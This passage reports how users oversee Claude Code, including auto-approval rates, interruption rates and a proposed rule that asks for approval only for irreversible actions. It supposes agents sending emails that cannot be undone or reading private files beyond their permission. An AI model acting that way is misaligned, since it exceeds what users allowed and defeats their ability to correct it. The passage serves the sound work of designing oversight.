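Approvals also take users' attention, and many users turn them off. Newer users ran Claude Code with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in. Stepping in works if the user can still undo the action, such as a file edit, but not if the agent has already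 sent an email.

A narrower rule could require approval only for irreversible actions. Claude classified about 0.8% of agents' tool actions on Anthropic's public API as irreversible, so this rule would produce about eight approval requests per thousand actions. It would miss some breaches of permission, since an agent can read private files without changing anything.
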